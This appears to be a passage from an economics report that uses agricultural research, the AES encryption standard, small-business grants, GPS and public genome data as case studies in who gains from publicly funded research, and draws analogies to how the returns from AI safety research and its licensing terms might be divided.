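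The choice of measure can change which projects look best. In a 2017 draft of that paper, Rao and colleagues ranked 412 evaluations by both the internal rate and the modified rate, and many moved by more than 100 places. Differences between regions were also smaller under the modified rate. The average internal rate was 67 per cent for research in the United States and 45 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa, but the average modified rates were 17.5 and 17 per cent. Some economists still defend the internal rate, and it shows whether a project beats the cost of borrowing. It is much less useful for choosing between a project that pays off quickly and one that pays off for decades.

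### The international research centres

CGIAR is a network of agricultural research centres that breeds better staple crops, mainly for poor countries. *The Payoff to Investing in CGIAR Research* (2020), a report for an American group that campaigns for farm research, estimates that CGIAR spent about $60 billion in present value over five decades and that the benefits were worth ten times as much.

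The research team later published the estimate in an academic journal. *Payoffs to a half century of CGIAR research* (Alston, Pardey and Rao 2021) combined the results of many earlier evaluations, reviewed nine studies of benefits worth billions of dollars, and estimated how much of the growth in farm productivity was due to CGIAR. All three methods gave a ratio of about 10. The agreement is reassuring, but the methods are not independent tests, because one team applied all three and they draw partly on the same literature.

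Much of this gain went to poor people through more plentiful and cheaper food. Governments in rich countries paid for a large part of the research, knowing that most of the benefits would go elsewhere. At a benefit-cost ratio of 10, the funding countries would break even if a tenth of the benefits reached their own citizens. The British grant for the detector did not break even for Britain, because the project's worldwide benefits were only twice its cost.

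### Cheaper food and the farmers' treadmill

Consumers benefit from new crop varieties through lower prices. The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service describes the benefits of a new seed as starting with the company that produces it, then spreading to farmers, to the businesses that buy the crop, and finally to consumers. Farmers who adopt the seed early do best, because they cut their costs before the price of the crop falls.

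In the 1950s, the agricultural economist Willard Cochrane compared this process to a treadmill. The table illustrates it with invented figures for a seed that cuts the cost of growing a tonne of grain from $90 to $75.

| Stage | Price per tonne | Profit with the new seed | Profit with the old seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new seed | $100 | Not available | $10 |
| A few farmers have adopted it | $100 | $25 | $10 |
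| Most farmers have adopted it | $85 | $10 | Loss of $5 |

By the last stage, adopters earn no more than they did at the start, and farmers who kept the old seed must switch or eventually stop growing grain. Consumers save $15 a tonne, the full cost reduction. A study would find that most of the gain went to farmers if it covered the first few seasons, but to consumers if it covered later ones.

The price falls by the full $15 only if farmers can expand production without raising their costs. If good land is scarce, landowners keep part of the gain, and a farmer who rents land may gain little even while the crop remains profitable.

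### Bt cotton

Bt cotton contains a gene from a soil bacterium that makes the plant poisonous to some of the caterpillars that eat it. Monsanto owned the gene, and the seed company Delta and Pine Land supplied the cotton varieties. Farmers could not legally copy the technology, so this case shows what happens when a company owns the result of research.

Falck-Zepeda, Traxler and Nelson (2000), in *Surplus Distribution from the Introduction of a Biotechnology Innovation*, adapted the usual surplus calculation to include the monopoly profits that a patent allows. They estimated that the first season of transgenic cotton, 1996, produced a worldwide gain of $240.3 million. Traxler and Falck-Zepeda, in *Introduction of Transgenic Cotton Varieties*, compared that season with the next.

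| Who gained | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| American farmers | $140.8 million (59%) | $80.0 million (42%) |
| Monsanto | $49.8 million (21%) | $67.1 million (35%) |
| Seed companies | $13.1 million (5%) | $17.7 million (9%) |
| American consumers | $21.6 million (9%) | $14.0 million (7%) |
| Rest of the world, net | $15.0 million (6%) | $11.2 million (6%) |
| Total | $240.3 million | $190.1 million |

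Monsanto could not take the whole gain because farmers could keep growing ordinary cotton and spraying it with insecticide. It had to price the gene low enough that switching left them better off. Consumers gained little, probably because too few farmers had adopted Bt cotton to lower the price much. Cotton farmers in other countries lost $21.6 million in 1996 because the world price fell and their costs did not.

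Two seasons are too few to establish a typical split, since the farmers' share fell by 17 percentage points in one year. The USDA Economic Research Service found that results for such crops differ across studies because researchers assumed different elasticities, yields, pest-control costs and effects abroad. A season's surplus also doesn't show whether Monsanto had recovered the cost of developing the gene.

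The companies' share over the life of the technology would be lower than in a single season, because patents expire. If the gene and seed companies kept their 1996 share of 26 per cent for 15 years and received nothing afterwards, while the technology stayed useful forever, they would receive about 14 per cent of the total present value at a discount rate of 5 per cent. That is still several times the 2.2 per cent that Nordhaus estimated for American innovators as a whole.

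### The tomato harvester

In the 1950s and early 1960s, researchers at the University of California developed a machine to harvest tomatoes for canning and a tomato tough enough to survive it. *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce*, an article in *Choices*, an American magazine on agricultural economics, gives the harvester as an example of a technology that provoked outright opposition. Opponents sued the university in 1979 for spending public money on a machine that, they argued, put people out of work and helped only large growers.

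Schmitz and Seckler (1970), in *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, estimated a gross social return of about 1,000 per cent on the research and development. Like the 700 per cent for hybrid corn, this can't be a compound annual rate, since a dollar growing by 1,000 per cent a year would become about $26 billion in ten years. After subtracting what it would have cost to compensate displaced workers for lost wages, they found that the net return was still highly favourable.

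Nobody paid the compensation, and the tomato pickers had no union to demand it. A high net return means the people who gained could have compensated the workers and still gained overall, but that possibility did not make the workers better off. Schmitz and Seckler concluded that governments need policies to share the benefits and costs of new technology more equally.

The workers' losses depended on how much they could earn in other jobs. Another article in Choices reports that the early machines needed 2.9 hours of harvest labour per ton of tomatoes, 60 per cent less than picking by hand, which saved about 4.35 hours per ton. At a hypothetical wage of $2 an hour, the grower saves $8.70 in wages, and if the machine costs $3 per ton, the gross gain is $5.70. The workers lose that $8.70 in income. If they soon earn 80 per cent of it in other jobs, their loss falls to $1.74 and society still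 gains about $4. If they find no other work, society is $3 worse off. In this example, the harvester produces a net gain only if the workers replace more than about a third of their lost earnings.

The harvester's effect on employment is uncertain. Choices points out that it also created work in canneries and elsewhere in tomato production, although pickers who lost their jobs did not necessarily get the new ones. It is also unclear how many of the old jobs would have lasted without the harvester. By one account in FERN, an American news organisation that covers food and farming, production would otherwise have moved to Mexico. In that case, many pickers would have lost their jobs anyway, and the harvester would be responsible for less of the harm.

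Many growers lost as well. The machines were expensive, which favoured large farms, and according to FERN they soon displaced 80 per cent of California's tomato growers. Growers had little time to adjust. *Contradictory Impacts*, from The Henry Ford, an American history museum, reports that machines harvested about 0.5 per cent of the state's crop in 1961, 20 per cent in 1965, 70 per cent in 1966 and nearly all of it by 1970.

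### How far the comparison holds for AI safety

The average return on farm research is a poor guide to the return on a safety method for the most capable AI models, because only a handful of developers could adopt the method. Many thousands of farmers each decide whether to plant a new seed, so one refusal hardly matters. If there were four AI developers of equal size and one decided against a safety method, a quarter of the market would go without it.

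The finding that adoption follows profit is more likely to carry over to AI safety research. Diamond reports that Griliches attributed much of the variation in how fast hybrid corn spread to the profits that seed producers and farmers could make. Sutch points to other causes as well, including the government's promotion campaign and the droughts of 1934 and 1936, after which more farmers switched. AI developers may likewise be slow to adopt safety methods that bring them little profit because they mainly protect bystanders.

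The treadmill also applies to companies that use AI, because there are many of them. The first travel agency to use a cheaper and more reliable AI agent can earn more while its rivals still pay the old costs. Once they have all adopted it, competition lowers prices and travellers get the saving. Measuring these companies' gains in the first year would therefore overstate what they keep in the long run.

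Judging by Bt cotton, a company that owns a safety method could take a substantial share of the gain, but would have to leave some to its customers because they can keep using the old product. If a regulator made the method compulsory and only one company had the right to sell it, customers could avoid buying it only by giving up the AI system altogether, so the owner could charge much more.

No one can charge for most published safety research, but companies can still profit from it, as seed companies did from public research on hybrid corn. They built that research into seed that farmers had to buy again every year. AI developers can similarly add a free safety method to a model and charge for access to the model, while the method itself remains a public good.

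The competitive crop market is a weaker comparison for AI because AI has fewer sellers. In the earlier hypothetical market, buyers received two-thirds of the gain from a cost cut when there were four sellers, but one-third when there was one. Buyers would therefore get most of the gain with four evenly matched developers, but not with a monopolist. A frontier developer's position is closer to Monsanto's in the cotton market than to a cotton farmer's.

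The benefits of farm research also start later than those of some AI safety research, but they last longer. In the evaluations that Rao and colleagues collected for their 2017 draft, benefits began on average about 6 years after the research started and ended after about 31. A new detector, by contrast, may be in use within months and obsolete within a few years.

The table compares two hypothetical projects that each cost $1 at the start and produce $1.05 a year while they are useful. The farm project matches the median benefit-cost ratio of 5.4 at a discount rate of 10 per cent.

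| Project | When it pays $1.05 a year | Benefit-cost ratio | Internal rate of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| New crop variety | Years 7 to 31 | 5.4 | 26% |
| AI safety method | Years 1 to 3 | 2.6 | 90% |

The safety method has a much higher internal rate of return than the crop variety but less than half its benefit-cost ratio. To match that ratio, the method would have to stay useful for about seven and a half years. A benefit-cost ratio from farm research therefore can't be applied to AI safety without an estimate of how long the safety method will stay useful.

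Avoided harm is the hardest difference between farm research and AI safety research to allow for, though farm research prevents harm too. Economists could value Bt cotton, which is protected from caterpillars, because the farmers who would have suffered the damage also buy the seed. The same approach works for AI safety when the customer would bear the harm. For example, if a company's AI agent might delete the company's code, how much the company would pay for a safer agent is evidence of what the safety is worth.

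Measuring gains through purchases doesn't work for bystanders, such as patients whose records don't leak, because they buy nothing. A benefit-cost ratio of 5 or 10 from crop research can't be used to estimate how much harm AI safety research prevents for them, or their share of the total gain.

Bystanders can also lose, as they did with the tomato harvester. Safety research may lead more organisations to use AI, and some of them will employ fewer people as a result. In the detector example, each hospital group valued the document agent at $200,000. Suppose that $150,000 of this was wages it no longer paid to clerks, and that the clerks replaced 60 per cent of their income in other jobs. The clerks would lose $60,000 per group, or $1.2 million across all 20, which is as much as the bystanders gained from fewer leaks. The total gain would fall from $4.5 million to $3.3 million, and the benefit-cost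 ratio from 2 to about 1.5.

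## Who gained from public technology funding

Seed companies profited from hybrid corn and Bt cotton because farmers had to buy new seed from them. Technology programmes vary even more in who can own the result. Nobody can charge for the encryption standard that NIST adopted in 2001, and the US government provides the GPS signal for free, but small firms can patent what they develop with government grants.

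### A free standard for encryption

The closest precedent for public AI safety research is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a method for scrambling data so only someone with the right key can read it. Like much safety research, AES is meant to prevent harm and must withstand deliberate attack. NIST, the agency that now houses the American AI testing centre, chose it in an open competition.

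The previous standard, DES, dated from 1977 and used 56-bit keys. By 1999, a team using almost 100,000 computers could find a DES key in 22 hours. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a machine that tried every DES key in one second would need about 150 trillion years to try every 128-bit key, the shortest AES uses. As a stopgap, organisations ran DES three times in a row, but this was slow, and AES is about six times faster on current hardware.

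Companies had little reason to replace the Data Encryption Standard (DES) themselves. Leech, Ferris and Scott (2018) describe the obstacles in *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017*. Export controls restricted sales of strong encryption abroad, and companies disagreed about what should replace DES. Many also distrusted government standards because the National Security Agency had helped design DES. A company that designed a free standard also could not charge others to use it.

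In 1997, NIST asked for encryption designs that anyone could use without paying royalties, according to NIST's *AES Development*. It received 21 and accepted 15, from companies and researchers in twelve countries. Cryptographers then tried in public to break them, while NIST compared their speed and memory use. NIST picked five finalists and in 2000 chose Rijndael, which two Belgian researchers had designed. Federal agencies must use encryption products that have passed NIST's tests, while private companies can choose whether to use them.

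NIST spent about $58 million on the programme between 1996 and 2017, in 2017 dollars. That averages $2.6 million a year, roughly the cost of one large AI Forge project.

### How the study reached its ratios

NIST commissioned Leech and colleagues to estimate the economic return from AES. In early 2018 they asked organisations that use or sell encryption what they would have spent or lost if AES had never existed. Users gave their encryption budget, the yearly growth in their use of encryption, and how much larger the budget would have to be if encryption were slower. If an organisation had a budget of $1 million in 2017 and would otherwise have needed $1.5 million, AES saved it $0.5 million that year, and less in earlier years when it encrypted less. Other questions covered data breaches, the cost of connecting incompatible systems, and sales that suppliers would have lost.

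Of the 169 respondents, 74 gave enough information for a direct estimate. Their combined gains rose from less than $2 million in 1998 to $399 million in 2017. Discounted to 1996 at 7 per cent a year, these gains were worth $875 million and NIST's costs were $30.6 million, a benefit-cost ratio of 29.

To scale up this result, the researchers first used a statistical model to predict the gains of the other 95 respondents based on their industry and type of organisation. They then divided the respondents' total gains in each industry by the share of the industry's workers that those respondents employed. The 45 respondents in manufacturing, for example, gained $907 million and employed 14.4 per cent of the industry's workers, so the estimate for all manufacturing is $6.3 billion.

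The table gives the results with interest at 7 per cent up to 2017. NIST's costs on the same basis are $127 million.

| Whose gains are counted | Gains | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The 74 respondents with usable figures | $3.6 billion | 29 |
| All 169 respondents | $8.9 billion | 70 |
| Seven sectors of the US economy | $250.6 billion | 1,976 |

NIST announced the last of the three ratios as the estimate for the whole economy, but it is the least reliable. The next table shows how much the scaling changes each industry's share.

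| Sector | Respondents | Share of respondents' gains | Share of scaled-up gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 13 | 7% | 50% |
| Professional and technical services | 41 | 26% | 18% |
| Finance and insurance | 42 | 35% | 12% |
| Education | 12 | 1% | 9% |
| Public administration | 16 | 5% | 8% |
| Manufacturing | 45 | 12% | 3% |
| Information | 47 | 14% | 1% |

Half of the $250.6 billion comes from 13 replies from health care organisations. Those organisations employed fewer than one in 200 of the sector's workers, so the researchers multiplied their gains by 224. In the information sector, where respondents employed more than half of the workers, the researchers multiplied the gains by only 1.7.

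The first step is also doubtful. The 74 respondents with usable figures gained an average of $49 million each, but the model assigns the other 95 an average of $56 million. Some of those 95 may have given no figures because AES had saved them little. Organisations that valued AES may also have been more likely to answer the survey.

Leech and colleagues concede "great uncertainty" in their results but consider them too low. Many respondents reported benefits they could not quantify. The researchers also assumed that, without AES, organisations would have had to deal with only one additional encryption method, although many respondents expected more.

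### What would have happened without AES

The result depends heavily on how soon another standard would have replaced DES. Leech and colleagues assume the market would have stayed fragmented until about 2005, when the International Organization for Standardization approved Camellia, a Japanese method very similar to AES. Yet 88 per cent of the present value of the 74 respondents' gains comes after 2005. The table shows Leech and colleagues' ratio with different shares of those later gains and all of NIST's costs included.

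| Share of gains after 2005 that depended on AES | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|
| All | 29 |
| Half | 16 |
| None | 3.5 |

The researchers give two reasons for counting the later gains. First, without AES, several encryption methods would probably have stayed in use after 2005, which would have kept costs high. In the survey, 71 per cent of those who answered the question expected a fragmented market without AES, and 19 per cent expected industry to agree on one alternative. Second, some experts told the researchers that Camellia would not have existed without NIST's competition.

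The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, in *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2019), doubts that the benefits amount to billions of dollars. He thinks cryptographers would have produced another method that people accepted and used. But he still believes the benefits of a trusted standard exceed its cost by orders of magnitude. Schneier helped design Twofish, one of the five finalists and the alternative that survey respondents named most often.

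Even the ratio of 3.5 compares the gains of only 74 organisations with everything NIST spent, so AES almost certainly repaid NIST's costs many times over. The return to society is less clear because companies had costs too. Certifying a product usually costs its maker $50,000 to $100,000, and NIST's programme had issued 2,521 certificates for products containing AES by the end of 2017. At that price, certification would have cost makers $126 million to $252 million in total, or two to four times what NIST spent, although most of the certificates also cover other encryption methods.

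### How the gains from AES divide

The survey does not reliably show how the benefits of encryption were divided between buyers and sellers. Leech and colleagues count a supplier's additional revenue as profit by assuming that its costs would not have changed. They also count the higher price of a certified product as a benefit to the buyer, but a buyer who pays $10 more for something worth $10 more gains nothing, and the seller receives the $10.

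Any supplier could build AES into its products without paying for a licence, so competition probably passed much of the saving on to users. Companies such as Cisco, Microsoft and Apple still gained, because they could sell products that customers trusted.

The study values a breach at its average cost to the company that suffers it, including losses such as customers leaving. It therefore leaves out any further harm to the patients and bank customers whose data would otherwise have leaked. It also leaves out users in other countries. The gains to American organisations alone seem to have been enough to justify the cost, which makes the United States a "privileged group" in Olson's sense.

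Companies adopted AES slowly even though it was free. Private data centres first used it in 2010 on average, about eight years after the standard took effect, and finished switching in 2014. More than three-quarters of private users said the change required significant hardware or software upgrades. A free AI safety method could face a similar delay if customers have to rebuild their systems to use it.

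### Grants to small firms

The US Small Business Innovation Research programme pays small firms to develop new technology and lets them own what they invent. Economists measure the effect of such grants by comparing applicants that reviewers ranked just above the funding cut-off with those ranked just below it. These firms are likely to be very similar, so if the winners do better afterwards, the grant is probably the reason. The comparison also approximates the marginal return, since the firms just above the cut-off would lose their grants if the budget were slightly smaller.

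Sabrina Howell (2017) studied grants from the US Department of Energy in *Financing Innovation*. An early-stage grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, and also increased its patents and revenue. The effects were larger for firms short of money. She attributes the effects mainly to the prototypes the grants paid for, rather than to the prestige of winning.

Clancy summarises another study comparing firms that narrowly won grants with firms that narrowly missed out. A grant of €1.6 million produced patents conservatively valued at about €2 million to the winning firm, or €1.25 per euro. The currency suggests a European programme, so the result may not apply to American grants. Other research suggests that spillovers raise the total to between two and four times the winner's gain. Clancy therefore estimates a total return of $2.50 to $5 per dollar, which implies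 that the winner receives between a quarter and a half of it.

Myers and Lanahan (2022) measured spillovers from Department of Energy grants directly in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*. This is difficult because the department may choose technologies that are already advancing fast, and patents would then increase even without the grants. However, some states add their own money when a local firm wins a federal grant, so two technologies can receive different amounts for reasons unrelated to their promise.

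The researchers linked grants to patents through the department's descriptions of the topics it wanted to fund. According to the National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5*, an earlier version of the study matched the wording of these descriptions to categories of patents. This method can detect spillovers that don't appear in patent citations.

Myers and Lanahan found that for each patent a grant recipient produced, others who benefited from the research produced three more. Sixty per cent of these spillovers were in the United States.

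| Who produces the patents | Patents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grant recipients | 1.0 | 25% |
| Others in the United States | 1.8 | 45% |
| Others abroad | 1.2 | 30% |

Suppose $10 million in grants leads to ten patents by the recipients, along with other American and foreign patents. The cost per patent is $1 million if an evaluator counts only the recipients' patents, about $360,000 with the other American patents, and $250,000 with the foreign ones as well. A study that followed only the recipients would miss most of the inventions.

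Patents are a rough guide to who gains, because some are worth millions and many are worth nothing. The other inventors spent their own money on research, and an evaluator would have to subtract that spending from their gains. The table covers only inventors, so it doesn't show how much value they passed on to customers.

Many of the spillovers were in technologies substantially different from those the grants targeted. Spillovers from a safety grant could include methods for making AI more capable. In a patent count, these would register as benefits even if they added to the risk.

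### GPS

The US military began developing GPS in the 1970s to guide its own forces. Anyone can use its civilian signal without paying, so the signal is a public good.

The most widely quoted estimate of the value of GPS comes from *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System* (O'Connor et al., 2019), a study by the research institute RTI International for NIST. O'Connor and colleagues estimated that private use of GPS in the United States had produced about $1.4 trillion in benefits by 2017. They compared how several industries used GPS with what those industries could have done using other technology.

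About half of the total came from telecommunications, which uses GPS to keep networks synchronised. Another quarter came from telematics, such as tracking and routing delivery vehicles, and about a sixth from location services on phones and similar devices. The total excludes the military value of GPS, although the government built it for military use.

The study also estimated that losing GPS would cost the country about $1 billion a day. At that rate, an outage of less than four years would cost as much as the total benefit from more than three decades of use. The daily cost is high partly because far more people use GPS now than in its early years. Users also stop maintaining alternatives once they rely on a free service, so losing it suddenly costs more than never having had it. Evaluators should therefore not use the cost of an outage as the yearly return on the original research.

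The US government has recently spent roughly $1 billion to $2 billion a year on GPS. It needs the satellites for its own forces, so most of this spending is not a cost of civilian use, just as most of the cost of Inspect is not a cost of sharing it. The benefit-cost ratio of opening the signal to civilians is therefore much higher than that of the whole programme.

The $1.4 trillion figure does not show how much went to phone makers, delivery companies or their customers. Anyone may build a receiver, so competing companies have probably passed much of the gain on to customers. A company with few rivals can still profit more from the free signal, for example by building a receiver into a phone that customers strongly prefer.

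### Whether companies keep the rewards

The economist Mariana Mazzucato, in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), argues that the public takes much of the risk of developing new technology while companies keep most of the rewards. Her best-known and probably strongest example is Apple's iPhone. American military programmes paid for GPS and the network the internet grew from. DARPA also funded the project that led to Siri, the phone's voice assistant, and public money supported early research on touchscreens and batteries. Apple's shareholders earned very large profits from a product that depended on all this work.

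Mazzucato also points to two loans that the US Department of Energy backed at about the same time, $465 million to Tesla and $535 million to the solar manufacturer Solyndra. Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011, leaving taxpayers with most of the loss. Tesla repaid its loan with interest in 2013, but taxpayers received no share of the large rise in the company's value. These were loans for manufacturing rather than research grants, but they show how the public can bear a loss without sharing in a success.

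There is good evidence that governments fund earlier and more widely useful research than companies do. Clancy notes that about a third of US government R&D is basic research, compared with 7 per cent of private R&D. He also reports Dyèvre's finding that patents held by government agencies are used by a wider range of technologies and are more likely to anticipate new kinds of technology.

It is hard to show that the iPhone would not have existed without public research, or to judge public funding from a list of its successes. Dyèvre gives two similar examples, the Department of Energy's early work on batteries and NASA's work on growing plants in space, which contributed to vertical farming. He writes that advocates of state-led innovation celebrate such cases, while many others regard them as cherry-picked examples of an inefficient use of resources.

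The main reply to Mazzucato is that consumers and taxpayers also receive much of the reward. A phone is worth more to most buyers than they pay for it. Clancy adds that a private investor gains nothing when research benefits other companies, but a government can tax all of them. These taxes already give the public something like an ownership share in every company that uses publicly funded research.

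Both sides can be partly right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a phone costs $500 to supply, sells for $800 and is worth $1,400 to its buyer.

| Who gains | Gain | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | $600 | 67% |
| Company, after 21 per cent tax | $237 | 26% |
| Taxpayers | $63 | 7% |

The reply is right that the buyer receives most of the gain. But a taxpayer who never buys the phone shares only in the $63, despite having helped to pay for the research. If the company shifts its profit to a country with lower taxes, the $63 shrinks. Mazzucato's criticism of Apple for avoiding tax therefore weakens the part of the reply that relies on the tax system.

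Nordhaus's estimate that innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the value of innovation is strong evidence that, across the economy as a whole, most of the value goes to others. But his average predates smartphones, and the most profitable companies could have kept far more. Myers and Lanahan's results are also evidence against the idea that grant-winning firms keep most of the benefit, though many of the other beneficiaries are probably companies too.

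The evidence on taxes is closer to Mazzucato's side. By Campbell and colleagues' figures, the government recovers only a little over a third of what it spends on research, before interest. Taxpayers as a group may still come out ahead, because they also gain as consumers and workers. To settle the dispute for one product, an economist would need to measure how much more the product is worth to buyers than they pay for it, and estimate how much later it would have arrived without public research. The delay is much harder to estimate, because nobody can observe how technology would have developed without that research.

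### Which case fits which kind of safety research

The table compares the four cases on the features that separated farm research from AI safety research.

| Case | Adopters | Owner of the result | Sellers | Delay | Main gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | Thousands of organisations | Nobody can charge for it | Many | About eight years from standard to typical first use | Lower costs, fewer breaches |
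| Small-business grants | The winner, then firms that build on its work | The winner | Varies | Often a few years | New products |
| GPS | Very many firms and people | Government, which gives away the signal | Many makers of receivers, fewer of phones | Decades | Lower costs, new services |
| iPhone | A few phone makers | The company owns the product but not all the research behind it | Few | Decades | New product |

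AES is the best comparison for published tests and security tools that many organisations can use, such as the detector for hidden instructions. Thousands of companies could install such a detector, and rival suppliers could build it into their products. Hospitals and other users would then probably receive much of the gain, though a survey of users would miss some benefits to patients.

AES is a better guide to how the returns on AI safety research might be divided than to how large they might be, because AES has lasted so long. If attackers had broken it at the end of 2004, three years after NIST published the standard, the 74 respondents' gains would have had a 1996 present value of only about $69 million, or 8 per cent of the total. Attackers may find ways around a detector for hidden instructions within months. The size of the AES return is a better guide for a method that would remain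 useful for many years, such as a reliable way to prove that software is correct.

The iPhone is a closer comparison for methods that only a frontier developer can build into its models. A few companies can combine free public research with their own computing power and data, then sell the result at a high price. The public's share of the gains depends on how much developers compete and where they pay tax.

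The small-business studies are most relevant to grants for new companies that audit AI systems or sell tools for monitoring them. A company that wins a grant can own the product and earn a return, while other firms learn from its work. Myers and Lanahan's results are also relevant to basic research on interpretability, since much of the value of that research may appear in other firms, countries and technologies.

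GPS is a good model for shared resources that cost little more when more people use them, such as a free testing tool or a public database of AI accidents, but a poor one for public computing centres, because two researchers cannot use the same chip time.

None of these cases is a good guide to research meant to prevent a catastrophe. AES comes closest, but its users had suffered real data breaches and could estimate how many more they might have had without it. Nobody can answer a similar survey about disasters that have never happened, so evaluators of that research have to return to break-even analysis.

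## How funding terms change who gains

Thousands of organisations could use AES for free because NIST had asked from the start for royalty-free designs. A funder of AI safety research makes a similar decision when it writes a grant agreement, which settles who may use the result and who may charge for it. The table lists the main options.

| Funding term | Effect on use | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
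| Open licence | Anyone can use the result | Customers, if developers compete |
| Sharing among programme members | Outsiders cannot use it | Members and their customers |
| University ownership with licensing | Depends on the fee and the number of licences | University, inventors and licensees |
| Prize | Depends on whether the winner keeps the rights | Winner |
| Repayment or equity | A royalty on sales raises prices, but a shareholding does not | Taxpayers, if the product succeeds |
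| Models or computing from a company | More researchers can do the work | Researchers, and the company whose models they study |

In the United States, universities usually own the inventions that come from their publicly funded research. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities, non-profits and small firms own the inventions they make with federal money. In return, they must report each invention, try to get it used and share any royalties with the inventors. Universities must give preference to small firms when licensing inventions, and a company with the exclusive right to sell an invention in the United States must generally manufacture it there.

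The government may use such an invention without paying. It can also force the owner to license the invention to others if the owner is not putting it to use or if health or safety requires it. Agencies went more than forty years without using this power. If a university gave one company exclusive rights to a patented safety method, the Pentagon could still use the method for free, but a private hospital would have to pay whatever the company charged.

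### The same result under different licences

Suppose a university uses a public grant to find a way to stop AI agents from following hidden instructions. A thousand businesses could use the method, and supplying it costs a developer $20,000 per business over the method's useful life. Half of the businesses value it at $100,000 and half at $40,000. Each business that uses it also spares bystanders $10,000 of harm.

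Members of the funding programme sell products that suit 600 of these businesses, 300 in each group. The other 400 need something the members don't sell, such as a model they can run on their own computers. When more than one developer has the method, competition pushes the price down to cost plus any licence fee.

A company with an exclusive licence can reach the same 600 businesses but has no such competition. If it charges $40,000, it sells to all 600 and makes a profit of $12 million. If it charges $100,000, it sells to only 300 but makes a profit of $24 million, so it chooses the higher price. It pays a quarter of this profit to the university. All the figures are invented.

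| Terms | Businesses using it | Gain to businesses | Company's profit | University's income | Gain to bystanders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open licence | 1,000 | $50m | None | None | $10m | $60m |
| Any developer may use it for $10,000 per business | 1,000 | $40m | None | $10m | $10m | $60m |
| Members only | 600 | $30m | None | None | $6m | $36m |
| One exclusive licence | 300 | None | $18m | $6m | $3m | $27m |

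Limiting the method to members cuts its use by 40 per cent, and licensing it to one company cuts its use by 70 per cent. A modest fee that any developer can pay brings in more for the university than the exclusive licence does, without reducing use. But if the fee rose above $20,000, half the businesses would stop buying. The members make no profit in this example because they compete fully with each other. If there were only a few members, they would keep part of the $30 million.

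An exclusive licence looks better if the method still needs work. Suppose turning it into a dependable product costs another $15 million. Under an open licence, rivals could copy the finished product, so no company would pay for the work and the method would go unused. An exclusive licensee would pay because it expects to earn $18 million, and the total gain after this cost would be $12 million. The government could do better by paying the $15 million itself and releasing the product openly, for a total gain of $45 million, but it would have to judge correctly that the product was worth finishing.

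### Evidence from genes and from Norwegian universities

The race to sequence the human genome provides unusually good evidence of how much an owner's restrictions reduce use. The public Human Genome Project, which began in 1990, put its results in the public domain. Celera, a private company, sequenced the genome between 1999 and 2001. Companies had to pay for Celera's data and negotiate a licence for any product they developed from it. These restrictions ended for each gene once the public project had resequenced it, and the project finished resequencing in 2003.

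*Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams, 2012) compared the 1,682 genes that Celera had held with other genes sequenced in the same year. By 2009, researchers had published an average of 1.2 papers per Celera gene and 2.1 per gene in the other group. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests using about 3 per cent of the Celera genes and 5.4 per cent of the others.

Williams concludes that Celera's protection reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent. The protection lasted two years at most, but Celera's genes still lagged in 2009. Because those genes might have been less promising to begin with, she also checked whether research on a gene increased once Celera lost control of it, and whether genes that Celera held for longer did worse than those it held briefly. Measures of how valuable a gene had looked beforehand did not predict when the public project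 would reach it, so the timing was close to accidental.

Academics could use Celera's data for free in non-commercial research, with restrictions on passing it on, but publications were still lower. A safety tool that is free for researchers but not for companies could have a similar problem, particularly if researchers hope to build a product later. Williams cites a similar result for genetically engineered mice that DuPont controlled. After DuPont's restrictions ended, citations to papers on those mice rose by 20 to 40 per cent compared with papers on other mice.

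Williams does not conclude that the world would have been better off without Celera. The prospect of ownership may have drawn the company into the race, and its entry may have sped up the sequencing of the whole genome. She suggests that paying Celera a lump sum to release the genes could have kept the benefit of its entry without the restrictions.

Until 2003, Norwegian university researchers had full rights to their inventions, a rule known as the professor's privilege. A new law then gave the universities two-thirds of the income, according to PBS's *Did a Norwegian law inadvertently cut innovation in universities*. Hvide and Jones (2018) used records of Norwegian workers, companies and patents to compare university researchers with other Norwegians before and after the change. University researchers' rates of starting companies and patenting both fell by about 50 per cent, and the quality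 of their start-ups and patents also fell.

Hvide and Jones think the most likely cause is the researchers' loss of income. Suppose an invention would bring in $300,000, and its inventor would do the extra work of commercialising it for no less than $150,000. The inventor would go ahead under the old rule, but not for a third of the income, $100,000.

The Celera study seems to favour weaker ownership and the Norwegian study stronger ownership, but Williams measured what other people did with an existing discovery, while Hvide and Jones measured how hard researchers worked to produce and sell new inventions. Norway's reform also didn't make anything free. It only moved income from the researcher to the university, so the Norwegian result doesn't show that open licences discourage invention.

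A funder can act on both findings by paying researchers well and letting anyone use the results. A grant covers the cost of the research, so a safety researcher needs patent income less than a Norwegian professor who worked on a start-up in the evenings. The Norwegian evidence matters more after the grant ends, when somebody has to turn a prototype into a product. A funder could pay for that work separately, or give the researchers a bonus when developers adopt their method.

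### What AI Forge asks of universities

AI Forge, the American programme for university research on AI for national security, departs from the usual arrangement, in which universities own the intellectual property and license it. The programme's forum is for universities, government bodies and frontier developers. DARPA told universities in its June 2026 notice that forum participants will share the intellectual property, "preferably under liberal open-source licensing", and that universities unable to accept a shared arrangement should not respond.

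On one reading of "preferably", universities publish their results for everyone unless there is a good reason not to. A small developer, a foreign company or a hospital that builds its own tools could then use them for free. On the other reading, universities must share their results with the forum but can choose whether to publish them. Outsiders would then benefit only if they bought a safer product from a member or, as bystanders, if members' products did less harm. In the earlier example, 1,000 businesses would use the method on the first reading and 600 on the second.

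The forum has since moved towards the open reading. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* says in its answers to universities that projects should use permissive open-source licences, which let anyone who has the software copy, change and sell it. It encourages the Apache 2.0 licence and allows an equivalent if the government approves. Apache 2.0 also gives users the right to use any of the contributor's patents that the contributed software needs, so a university could not give away its code and then charge users for a patent on the method inside it. The MIT licence, which the June notice gave as an example, has no express patent clause.

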